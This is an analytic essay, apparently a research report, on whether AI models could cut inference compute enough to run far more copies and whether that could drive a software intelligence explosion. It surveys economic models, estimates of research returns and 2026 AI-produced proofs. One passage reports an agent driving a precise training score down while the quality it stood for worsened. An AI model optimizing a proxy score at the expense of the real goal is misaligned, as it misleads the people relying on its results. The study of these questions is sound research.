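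A more basic limitation is that XLab measured training compute, while the number of copies depends on inference compute. Multi-query attention brought no training gain, but in the 2019 experiments that introduced it, it made generating a token 12 times as fast, cutting the time from 46 microseconds to 3.8, with almost no change in translation quality. Reading the input became only 1.13 times as fast. Engineers can measure a speed-up like this without training a model, because speed depends on the model's shape and not on what it has learned. An AI looking for ways to reduce inference compute could therefore see the possible saving immediately, and would need larger runs only to check that quality had not dropped.

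The Transformer also first beat competing models at a scale that is small by current standards. OpenAI's inference chips of autumn 2025 could have done the arithmetic for that training run, 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, in about 0.03 seconds. Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many scale-dependent effects. Josephson sees this as an advantage for companies with a lot of compute, and those are the companies whose models would be doing the search.

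Some ideas may work only in models that are large even by today's standards. Epoch AI says that training models to reason would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, which was too weak to benefit, but became very important for models on the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Nobody can tell in advance which of today's failed ideas would work in larger models.

Better training data can also save compute, and this saving may depend less on scale. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early distilled model, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. A model with 40% fewer parameters would allow at most 1.7 times as many copies, and distillation requires a larger model that has already been trained.

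### Experiments need chips too

Even a model with excellent ideas has to test them, and experiments use the same chips that an efficiency gain is supposed to free. How much this slows the search depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments, for instance by choosing better ones to run.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with a standard formula from economics. If K is the compute a company uses for research and L is its research labour, human or artificial, its effective research effort is

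F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, shows how easily labour can replace compute. Above 1, extra labour can make up for missing compute. Below 1, a shortage of either input eventually stops progress, however much there is of the other. The table shows what happens to research effort if compute stays fixed and the two inputs start with equal weight:

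| Value of σ | Effort with 10× the labour | Effort with 100× the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| Close to 0 | 1.0× | 1.0× |

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek had responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. A company that keeps its costs down will choose inputs so that

ln(K ÷ L) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If compute becomes cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using far more of it per employee, the two are easy to substitute. With 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, the result was σ = 2.58.

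Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version of the model, in which progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the company's best models:

E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

The factor x is the benefit of extrapolating from small runs. If a test at a thousandth of full size gives a reliable answer, x is 1,000. This version gave σ = −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

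The same data support opposite conclusions depending on how the price of compute is measured. A single FLOP became much cheaper relative to wages, so the growing use of compute looks like substitution for labor. But the best models grew so quickly that a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and companies still spent a larger share of their money on compute, which suggests that they need compute and labor together.

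Neither answer is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The ratio behind the second version therefore never changes in their data, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio changed. The optimistic answer is also fragile. When they calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, although they describe the result as qualitatively similar. With data only from 2020 onwards, σ was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67.

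Work from 2026 has made the problem clearer but has not measured it better. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, experiment compute, inference compute and training compute as four separate bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves shortages of experiment and training compute to future research.

The pessimistic version probably overstates how hard it is to find ways to run copies with less compute. It rests on the assumption that experiments have to grow with a company's largest models, but a company that wants to run its current quality of model with less compute has a fixed target, which may be fairly small. The initial training of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A tenth of the inference chips OpenAI had in autumn 2025 could do the arithmetic for about seven such runs a month. Each run would still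 take weeks, so time may limit full-size tests of a new design more than compute does.

A company must also be willing to let AI use its chips this way. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models, doubted this in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 response to the *AI 2027* scenario. He expected companies to spend most of their scarce compute on fairly certain gains for the next model rather than give AI researchers free use of billions of dollars' worth. As a test, he proposed that companies would put research ahead of serving customers if extra research compute led to very rapid progress, so a fall in research's share of compute would support his view. OpenAI's research share fell in 2025, but less certain figures for 2026 suggest that it rose again, which would be evidence against his view by the same test.

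### What a score leaves out

Models improve their work by trying something, checking the score and trying again. This gives them a large advantage in speeding up programs that run on a chip, because they can find out in seconds whether a change worked. That advantage may not carry over to designing new language models, because judging a design takes a training run and then many tests, some of which measure qualities that are hard to quantify.

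Rybin (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, gave the model ten open problems from each of several public collections, covering areas such as scheduling and network design. Each task was to find the best solution and prove that no better one exists. Rybin reports that a single Astra agent beat all human-designed software, taking about half an hour on average.

Rybin also gave Astra a small neural network for recognising pictures, with 4.6 million parameters, and asked it to minimise a standard measure of error on the training pictures. Astra steadily reduced the error, and the network got every training picture right. But on new pictures it was right only 70% of the time, against 85% for a network trained in the usual way. Rybin had asked for mathematical bounds and hadn't specified that the network should work on new pictures, so the test doesn't show that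 Astra is bad at training networks. It does show that a system can improve a precise score while the quality the score is meant to represent gets worse, if nobody checks that quality separately.

Small losses in quality are also hard to detect. Suppose a company's model answers 80% of test questions correctly and a cheaper design answers 79%. If each model gets its own random set of questions, the uncertainty in the difference is about √(0.32 ÷ n), where n is the number of questions per model. To make the difference twice as large as the uncertainty, the company needs

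n = 0.32 ÷ 0.005² = 12,800

questions for each. Giving both models the same questions reduces the number, but a loss that affects only a few rare kinds of request could still escape notice. And some qualities have no answer key. Lambert mentions an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and doubts that an AI supervisor could notice such a change in character.

Useful effects can be just as hard to anticipate. When Lambert and his colleagues built the model Tülu 3, they added a small set of examples to teach it to follow instructions. The examples also made it better at mathematics and reasoning, which Lambert calls a lucky find. A search that measured only how well the model followed instructions would have missed most of the benefit.

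Full-size tests are slow, but developers can partly get around this by extrapolating from a series of small ones. A design that loses at every small size, but by less as the size grows, may win at a larger size, and a single small test wouldn't show this. Gundlach and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which these trends had nearly the same slope for different designs, and in those cases one small test is roughly enough. Models can run these series themselves, and a model that became better than people at interpreting them would in effect raise Whitfill and Wu's x.

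Extrapolation also has limits. In XLab's tests, sparse attention's gain rose from 0.52 to 0.96 as the number of parameters increased 2.2-fold. Extending that trend as a power law predicts a tenfold gain at about two billion parameters, which is more than XLab's review attributes to sparse attention at any size. A longer series of runs would give a better forecast, but usually only of how well the model predicts text. Separate tests are needed to show whether the model can still find one line in a long program or finish a day's work without losing track.

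### New ideas for old problems

In his essay, Lambert also questioned whether models can have the right kind of idea. He expected AI to speed up work on narrow measures, such as the speed of code on a chip or the error in predicting text. He thought that decisions like the one to train GPT-3, or to scale up the training that produced OpenAI's o1, come from researchers who spend a long time looking through data, develop an intuition, and sometimes risk a large training run on it. Training a model to do better at known tasks might narrow what it can do. Lambert also repeated the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel's question to Amodei about why models that had memorised most human knowledge had not connected any of it into a discovery.

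Ryan Greenblatt replied in the comments that *AI 2027* does not predict that faster coding alone will transform research. Greenblatt thought that AI able to do all the engineering would speed up research about threefold, less than the scenario's fivefold. In the scenario, the larger effects come only once AI is better than people at all of research, including the messy parts, and getting from one stage to the other would take about five years at the normal human pace. This answers the criticism that the forecast overlooks research judgement, but it doesn't show that models will acquire it.

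Since then, models have answered Patel's question in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results produced by AI. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In messages quoted by her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, she wrote that the AI's proof relies on "a completely new bizarre code", unlike those researchers had been using (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*). The model had therefore gone beyond known designs, though she found the paper so badly written that she needed AI to read it.

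A more practical-sounding case came in November. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as cables joining a group of towns. Any method has to look at all m possible links, so the best possible running time is proportional to m. Researchers achieved this in 1995 with an algorithm that makes random choices. Without randomness, the best known guarantee, from 2000, was proportional to m × α. Cristian notes in *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?* that α grows so slowly that it is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist.

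Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed that factor in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). They wrote that the main ideas came entirely from GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says the question had been a huge open problem for decades and that Moshkovitz had spent about two years on it.

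The case is good evidence that models can supply a new idea for an algorithm that experts have studied for generations. It is weaker evidence that they can find a better neural network, because success there is harder to verify. Khanna, Putterman and Song could check the new algorithm by reasoning alone, and a valid proof covers every network of every size. No comparable proof can show that a new kind of language model will write good programs. Its developers have to train it to find out, and success at one size doesn't guarantee success at a larger one.

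A proof about running time may also save no time in practice. Removing a factor of at most 4 makes little difference, and may make none if each step of the new method takes longer. In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm for the same problem that they could prove was as fast as any method based on comparing costs, up to a constant factor, although they couldn't say how fast that was. If the new algorithm also works by comparing costs, the older one already ran in time proportional to m. The new proof would then add to what people know about the problem, but might not help computers find spanning trees any faster.

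The same caution applies to a result about multiplying large matrices, which makes up most of a model's arithmetic. The usual method takes about n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model proved in November 2026 that the lowest achievable exponent is 9/4. For n = 10,000, going from n³ to n^(9/4) would mean 1,000 times fewer operations if nothing else changed. But the exponent leaves out the constant factor, and earlier methods with low exponents had constants so large that the methods were unusable on real chips. Fewer multiplications would also do little for a copy that spends its time waiting for data from memory.

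So the claim that models can only recombine what people already know has not held up, but the part of Lambert's argument about judgement is better supported. People still set the research priorities at OpenAI, and a model may not identify which of its findings are important. In the matrix paper, the model proved a limit on simple circuits that researchers had been seeking since the 1970s, but only as a step towards its main result. Nobody at OpenAI noticed until two outside mathematicians pointed it out. A saving in running costs would be harder to overlook because it would lower the company's bills, but that would happen only after someone had decided to build the model that contained it.

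### A crowded search

Thousands of engineers are looking for the same savings, and each one they find leaves one fewer for models to find. Epoch AI asks why nobody has already found innovations that greatly improve models at a fixed amount of compute, if they are easy to find. Anyone who expects a sudden tenfold saving has to explain why these engineers haven't found it.

Leading companies may already have found some of the large savings. Josephson quotes Amodei as saying that these companies regularly find ways to get more from the same compute. Most give about a 1.2-fold gain and some about twofold, but "every once in a while" one gives about tenfold. Amodei was writing about training. Anthropic has not published a list of these discoveries, so outsiders can't check how large they were or how well they combined. Still, his remark suggests that large gains are rare but have not run out.

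The spanning-tree problem also weakens the argument from crowding. It is simple to state, and generations of specialists had tried to solve it, yet a model that anyone could pay to use was able to do so. In the same month, OpenAI published an AI-written algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under a set of simple constraints. The number of steps the algorithm needs depends on how many variables and constraints there are, not on how large the numbers in them are. Finding such an algorithm had been another of the field's oldest goals (Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*). A long search by capable people is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that nothing remains to be found. The comparison isn't exact, because research on efficient models has attracted far more money than research on spanning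 trees.

Models from different companies may also reach the same idea at about the same time. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of an algebraic relative of the P versus NP conjecture, and OpenAI released its own proof later that day. Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar. If efficiency research went the same way, several companies could find a large saving within days of each other, even if each tried to keep its method secret.

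If a large saving is found, it may be hard to say who found it. A saving is "found by models alone" if models chose the problem, had the idea, tested it and recognised that it worked. None of the savings that OpenAI and Google have described meets that standard, since people at least chose the goals. The spanning-tree algorithm comes close, but people checked it and wrote it up as a paper they could explain. OpenAI has not disclosed how much its researchers steered the work behind the linear-programming paper and others in the same batch.

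A saving is "found sooner because of models" if people would eventually have found it without them. Sol's faster chip code probably counts, because specialists write such code too and might have found much of the same saving with more time. A joint discovery could also qualify, for example if a researcher had an idea that would have taken a year to test and a group of agents tested it in a month.

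Finding the usual savings faster can increase the number of copies as much as an original idea can. If models never had an original idea about efficiency but doubled the speed at which companies found the usual savings, a tenfold gain would take about one year instead of the roughly two years it takes at the estimated trend. This assumes that the usual savings don't become harder to find, which is a strong assumption when most of the easy ones have already been found.

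### Which doubts have held up

Models might fail to find a large saving because new designs are hard to judge, and the results of 2026 weakened this reason less than the others. The year's striking successes were on problems where a proof could be checked or a quantity measured. There is no published case of a model finding a kind of language model that needs much less compute and establishing that it was just as good.

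The second-ranked explanation is that large gains depend on scale. Nothing in 2026 contradicted it, but the evidence concerns training, and an AI can measure most savings in speed and memory without a large run. The shortage of compute for experiments ranks third because it is still plausible but has barely been measured. Whitfill and Wu's two answers span nearly the whole range of possibilities, and searching for more efficient models of today's quality takes less compute than searching for the next frontier model.

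The argument that engineers would already have found any large saving has weakened more. The published savings found by AI are all small, as the argument would lead us to expect, but models have now solved several problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. The claim that models can't produce new ideas has weakened most. The only part that still holds is that people choose which ideas to pursue, and a company could change that whenever it trusted its models enough to let them decide how to use its compute.

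## Would extra copies find further savings?

A company that reduces the compute its models need can run more copies and assign some of them to finding further savings. If those copies succeed, the same chips can run even more of them, and the cycle repeats. But each round is harder than the last, because researchers usually find the easy savings first.

### The loop and its threshold

Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) illustrates these two opposing effects with a toy model in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 2 papers, the second 6 and the third 18, one AI finishes the first doubling in two months, two AIs finish the second in three, and four AIs finish the third in four and a half. The workforce keeps doubling, but progress slows down. If the doublings instead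 require 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. If this pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, so something would have to slow progress before then.

The returns to software research, r, measure which effect is stronger. They are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. To double efficiency once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. There are also twice as many copies to do it. If copies do all the research and never duplicate one another's work, each doubling takes

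2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. Below 1, progress slows, and above 1 it accelerates, which is the software intelligence explosion. The slow case in the toy model has an r of 0.63 and the fast case 1.71.

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a month, roughly what Eth and Davidson guess for AI that can do all the research.

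| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months to an 8-fold gain | Months to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 3.6 | 25 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 10 |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.7 | 6.3 |

Whether r is slightly above or below 1 matters a great deal for a thousandfold gain but very little for an eightfold one. For a company hoping for roughly ten times as many copies, it therefore matters more how long the first doubling takes, which is about seven months at the estimated trend of 3.22-fold a year.

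A company can also get a one-time increase in its number of AI researchers by moving compute to them. In the earlier example, where a threefold saving allowed 41 times as many AI researchers, they would end up using about two-thirds of the inference compute. After that, their number could grow only slightly faster than efficiency.

### When many copies work at once

Real copies would sometimes duplicate one another's work. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe the equation that economists normally use for this, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

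growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is efficiency, I is the amount of research under way and θ is a constant. The larger β is, the faster ideas get harder to find. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At lower values of λ, the gain is smaller because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The returns r are λ ÷ β.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden set λ at 0.6, so ten times as many copies would speed up progress only about fourfold (10^0.6). They also assume that half of software progress comes from research labour and half from compute for experiments, which stays fixed. That lowers the gain to about twofold (10^0.3). On these assumptions, if copies already did all the research, a tenfold efficiency breakthrough used entirely to run more copies would about double the pace of further research.

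Making copies think faster helps more than adding copies, because a fast researcher doesn't duplicate its own work. By the same formula, 30 times as many copies speed up software progress 2.8-fold, while making each copy think 30 times faster speeds it up 5.5-fold. Doing both speeds it up 15-fold. Five AI researchers surveyed about the same case expected AI progress as a whole to become between 2 and 20 times faster. Davidson and Houlden convert the average answer, fivefold, into a tenfold speed-up in software, so the formula's result is at least roughly in line with the survey.

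Duplication and fixed compute also change how long each doubling takes relative to the last. The factor becomes 2^(p × (1/r − 1)), where p is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last, and at r = 0.8 it takes 1.05 times as long. The threshold for r is still 1, but progress speeds up or slows down much more gradually. If r stayed at 1.2, efficiency would have to double 20 times, a millionfold gain, before the pace of progress doubled.

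r would probably fall from 1.2 over time. Davidson and Houlden assume that it falls steadily to zero as software approaches its eventual limit. With their middle estimates, r drops below 1 after training efficiency has improved about 70-fold. If r started at 1.07 instead, it would drop below 1, ending the acceleration, after about a fivefold improvement.

Nobody knows whether 0.6 is the right value of λ for AI. Copies of one model might duplicate each other's work more than people do, because they have the same parameters and training, or less, if they share their results immediately. Even the human figure is hard to estimate. Erdil and colleagues tried to separate λ from β using 67 years of American economic data. The number of researchers and productivity had risen so closely together that the data were worth about three independent observations. They could estimate the ratio r, provided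 research input had some effect, but they could not statistically reject a λ of zero, which would mean adding researchers makes no difference.

The Jones equation also lets any number of researchers work at the same time. It predicts that enough of them could make almost unlimited progress in five minutes, as Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. But experiments take time, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

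Whitfill and Wu's formula for research effort has a ceiling when its elasticity of substitution is below 1. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers an elasticity of 0.83, at which unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast as it is today. If labour and compute start with equal weight, ten times the labour makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and a hundred times the labour makes it six times as fast. The bottleneck reduces the benefit of extra copies from the start, but progress could still speed up greatly.

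Savings that require a new model are also delayed until that model is trained, however many copies are working. Adding this delay barely changed the results of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, because they assumed that companies would use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training.

### Research as a set of tasks

All of these formulas treat a large number of weak researchers as a substitute for a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI objects to this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If that is wrong, a company can't count on more copies of a limited model to replace its best researchers.

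Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks, some that AI can do and others that only people can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does per unit of inference compute. The tasks are complements, so even large gains on one can't make up for neglecting another, just as a team with unlimited programmers still needs someone to decide what to build.

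Let L be human labour, X the AI labour that the chips supply at their current efficiency, α the share of tasks AI can do, and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. As long as α is no more than X ÷ (L + X), the best arrangement is for people to do only the tasks that AI can't. Research capacity is then

R = (α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose there is one unit of human labour, AI can do 80% of the tasks and σ is 0.61. With 10 units of AI labour, the two terms in the brackets are 0.159 and 0.071, which gives a capacity of about 9.9. With 100 units, the first term shrinks to 0.037 and capacity rises to about 32.5. However much AI labour the company adds after that, the second term stays at 0.071, so capacity can't exceed

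L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)) = 1 ÷ 0.2^2.56 ≈ 62

A tenfold efficiency gain therefore raises research capacity 3.3-fold in this example. A second tenfold gain would raise it only to 52, because the human tasks limit the rest of the research. The table compares this with the case where AI can do 90% of the tasks.

| AI labour | Capacity with 80% of tasks automated | Capacity with 90% automated |
|---|---|---|
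| 10 units | 9.9 | 11 |
| 100 units | 32.5 | 68 |
| Unlimited | 62 | 367 |

With 10 units of AI labour, automating more tasks barely helps, because the same AI labour has to cover more work and capacity cannot exceed the total labour of 11 units. With 100 units, the same increase in automation doubles capacity. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth, because they increase the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can support. Capability gains let existing AI researchers do more kinds of work.

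Sustained acceleration needs both efficiency and capability to improve. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that humans still do become the bottleneck, an example of the Baumol effect in economics. If only capability improves, a fixed population of AI researchers faces ever harder problems. Tadepalli therefore defines two kinds of returns. Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles, which is r for the compute needed to run a model. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling on research capacity doubles for the same increase in research. An explosion happens only if both are above 1, and the lower of the two determines how fast progress accelerates in the long run.

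### Measuring the two kinds of returns

To estimate efficiency returns, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Both are continuous yearly rates, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor:

0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

The staff figure comes from leading AI companies and corresponds to growth of about 2.4-fold a year. The efficiency figure combines four estimates. Half the weight goes to the 3.22-fold yearly fall in running costs that Gundlach and colleagues calculated from prices, and the other three estimates, all about training, get a sixth each. Taken separately, they would give very different returns:

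| Measure of efficiency | Yearly rate | Returns it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost of open models, science questions | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Training of language models | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Training of image-recognition models | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The last row is so low because it leaves out the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, whose benefits grew with compute. With chips fixed, that row may deserve more than its one-sixth weight. The first row measures the right thing, but Li's hardware figures, if they applied, would cut the software gain to about 1.7-fold a year and the returns to only about 0.6.

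Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so capability is harder to measure. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and an earlier analysis attributes 46% of that growth to software. To turn a longer horizon into a share of research, Tadepalli estimates how human working hours are spread over short and long tasks. Above four hours, the share of work in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−1.31), so each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do. The capability returns are then

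(1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

where 0.458 is the software share before rounding, 1.93 the yearly growth rate of the horizon, and 0.39 is 1 − σ.

This looks well above 1, but the exponent of 1.31 comes from just 15 tasks, none of which took people longer than 18.5 hours. Fitting the curve to all tasks above one hour gives an exponent of 0.52 and lowers the returns to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, so a model that can do a ten-hour task of this kind may still fail at ten hours of ordinary research. No one has measured σ for AI research, and the value of 0.61 comes from an economic model of AI automation.

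### What the simulation found

To see how much these uncertainties matter, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs. In 95% of them, efficiency returns fell between 0.45 and 2.52 and capability returns between 0.60 and 8.22. Both were above 1 in 49% of the draws, which counts as an explosion. Only capability returns were above 1 in another 37%, and only efficiency returns were in 7%. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws.

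That last result is more robust because it depends only on which return is lower, not on whether either exceeds 1. It suggests that the compute needed to run copies is more likely to limit self-sustaining progress than the range of tasks they can do. The 49% figure depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

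The 49% is the share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and Tadepalli says it is not the probability of an explosion. Other reasonable ranges would produce a different share. An "explosion" in this sense can also be very mild. At returns of 1.07, doubling cumulative research would eventually speed up progress by only about 5%.

The task model overstates the chance of an explosion because it leaves out compute for experiments. Counting that compute as a research input would raise the growth rate of inputs from 0.86 to about 1.15 and lower the efficiency returns to 0.8. This corrects only the estimate from historical data, and extra AI labour would achieve even less if experiment compute then stopped growing.

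Two other omissions have the opposite effect, lowering the estimated chance of an explosion. The simulation would treat AI that chose research projects better than any person as only more efficient at that one task, so it misses an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. Tadepalli also assumes that AI never takes over every task. If it did, the human ceiling would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain. That condition holds in 56% of the draws, so by this rough calculation full automation would raise the estimate by seven percentage points. Superhuman judgement could matter much more, but there are no data to estimate its effect.

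### Why estimates of r differ

Published estimates lie on both sides of 1:

| Source | Central estimate | Range | What improved | Research input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Mainly the cost of running models | Staff at leading AI companies |
| Eth and Davidson | None | 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 with chips fixed | Efficiency and capability | Mainly numbers of researchers |
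| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Efficiency and capability | Researchers in computer vision, with adjustments |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | A chess program | Tests of proposed changes |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Training of language models | Published papers |

The chess estimate has the best data, so Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives it the most weight. Developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, log every test of a proposed change and record how much stronger each change makes the program. A gain of about 100 rating points is equivalent to doubling the computing power. For each of the other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate, and their central estimates range from 1.1 for linear programming to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Chess programs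 are still a narrow case, and a count of tests measures experiments more directly than thinking.

Some of the disagreement comes from deciding whose research to count. Ho and Whitfill got 1.89 by counting papers on language processing. But researchers in that field also borrowed ideas from others, such as residual connections, a feature of the Transformer inspired by work on computer vision. When they used OpenAI's staff and compute instead, the estimate fell to

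1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

where 1.1 is the growth rate of training efficiency, 1.3 that of compute spending and 0.85 that of staff. This version ignores everything OpenAI learned from outsiders. The choice can change the answer completely. Research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grow by about 23% a year, far more slowly than at OpenAI. Putting that rate into Tadepalli's calculation would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 4.4. The sector-wide figure is probably too broad, since much of that work has no effect on leading models, but a single company's staff is too narrow.

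The estimates also differ in what they count as an improvement. Davidson and Houlden started from 1.4, an estimate for computer vision. They doubled it to 2.8 because better training also produces more capable models, then raised it to 4 for improvements made after the main training phase. They then lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer get the easy gains that come with each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen over time. The final figure is close to the first only because these large adjustments, most of them judgements, nearly cancel out.

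The capability adjustment is irrelevant to the number of copies. Davidson and Houlden also estimate r for running efficiency alone, at 1 to 2, but they don't lower it for a fixed supply of chips. Applying their two reductions, for fixed compute and fixed scale, would lower that range to roughly 0.4 to 0.8.

Ho and Whitfill reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input. If compute stays fixed and only labour grows, r falls to a third of its measured value. That puts all their estimates below 1, including the highest, which falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

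A later essay from Epoch AI argues that earlier estimates were also too low in one respect, because they assumed that training efficiency grew threefold a year when the rate may be closer to tenfold. On the logarithmic scale used for r, this correction roughly doubles the estimates. But the essay also warns that much of this growth may have come from training with more compute rather than from research effort, and its author came to think an explosion less likely overall.

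The evidence suggests that r is below 1 for reductions in the compute needed to run AI on a fixed stock of chips, but not strongly enough to rule out an r above 1. With r below 1, extra copies would still find savings, but each doubling of efficiency would take longer than the last. If copies did all the research without duplication and the first doubling took seven months, as on the current trend, an eightfold gain (three doublings) would take about 19 months at r = 1.2. At r = 0.6, it would take three years, and a fourth doubling would take more than two years.
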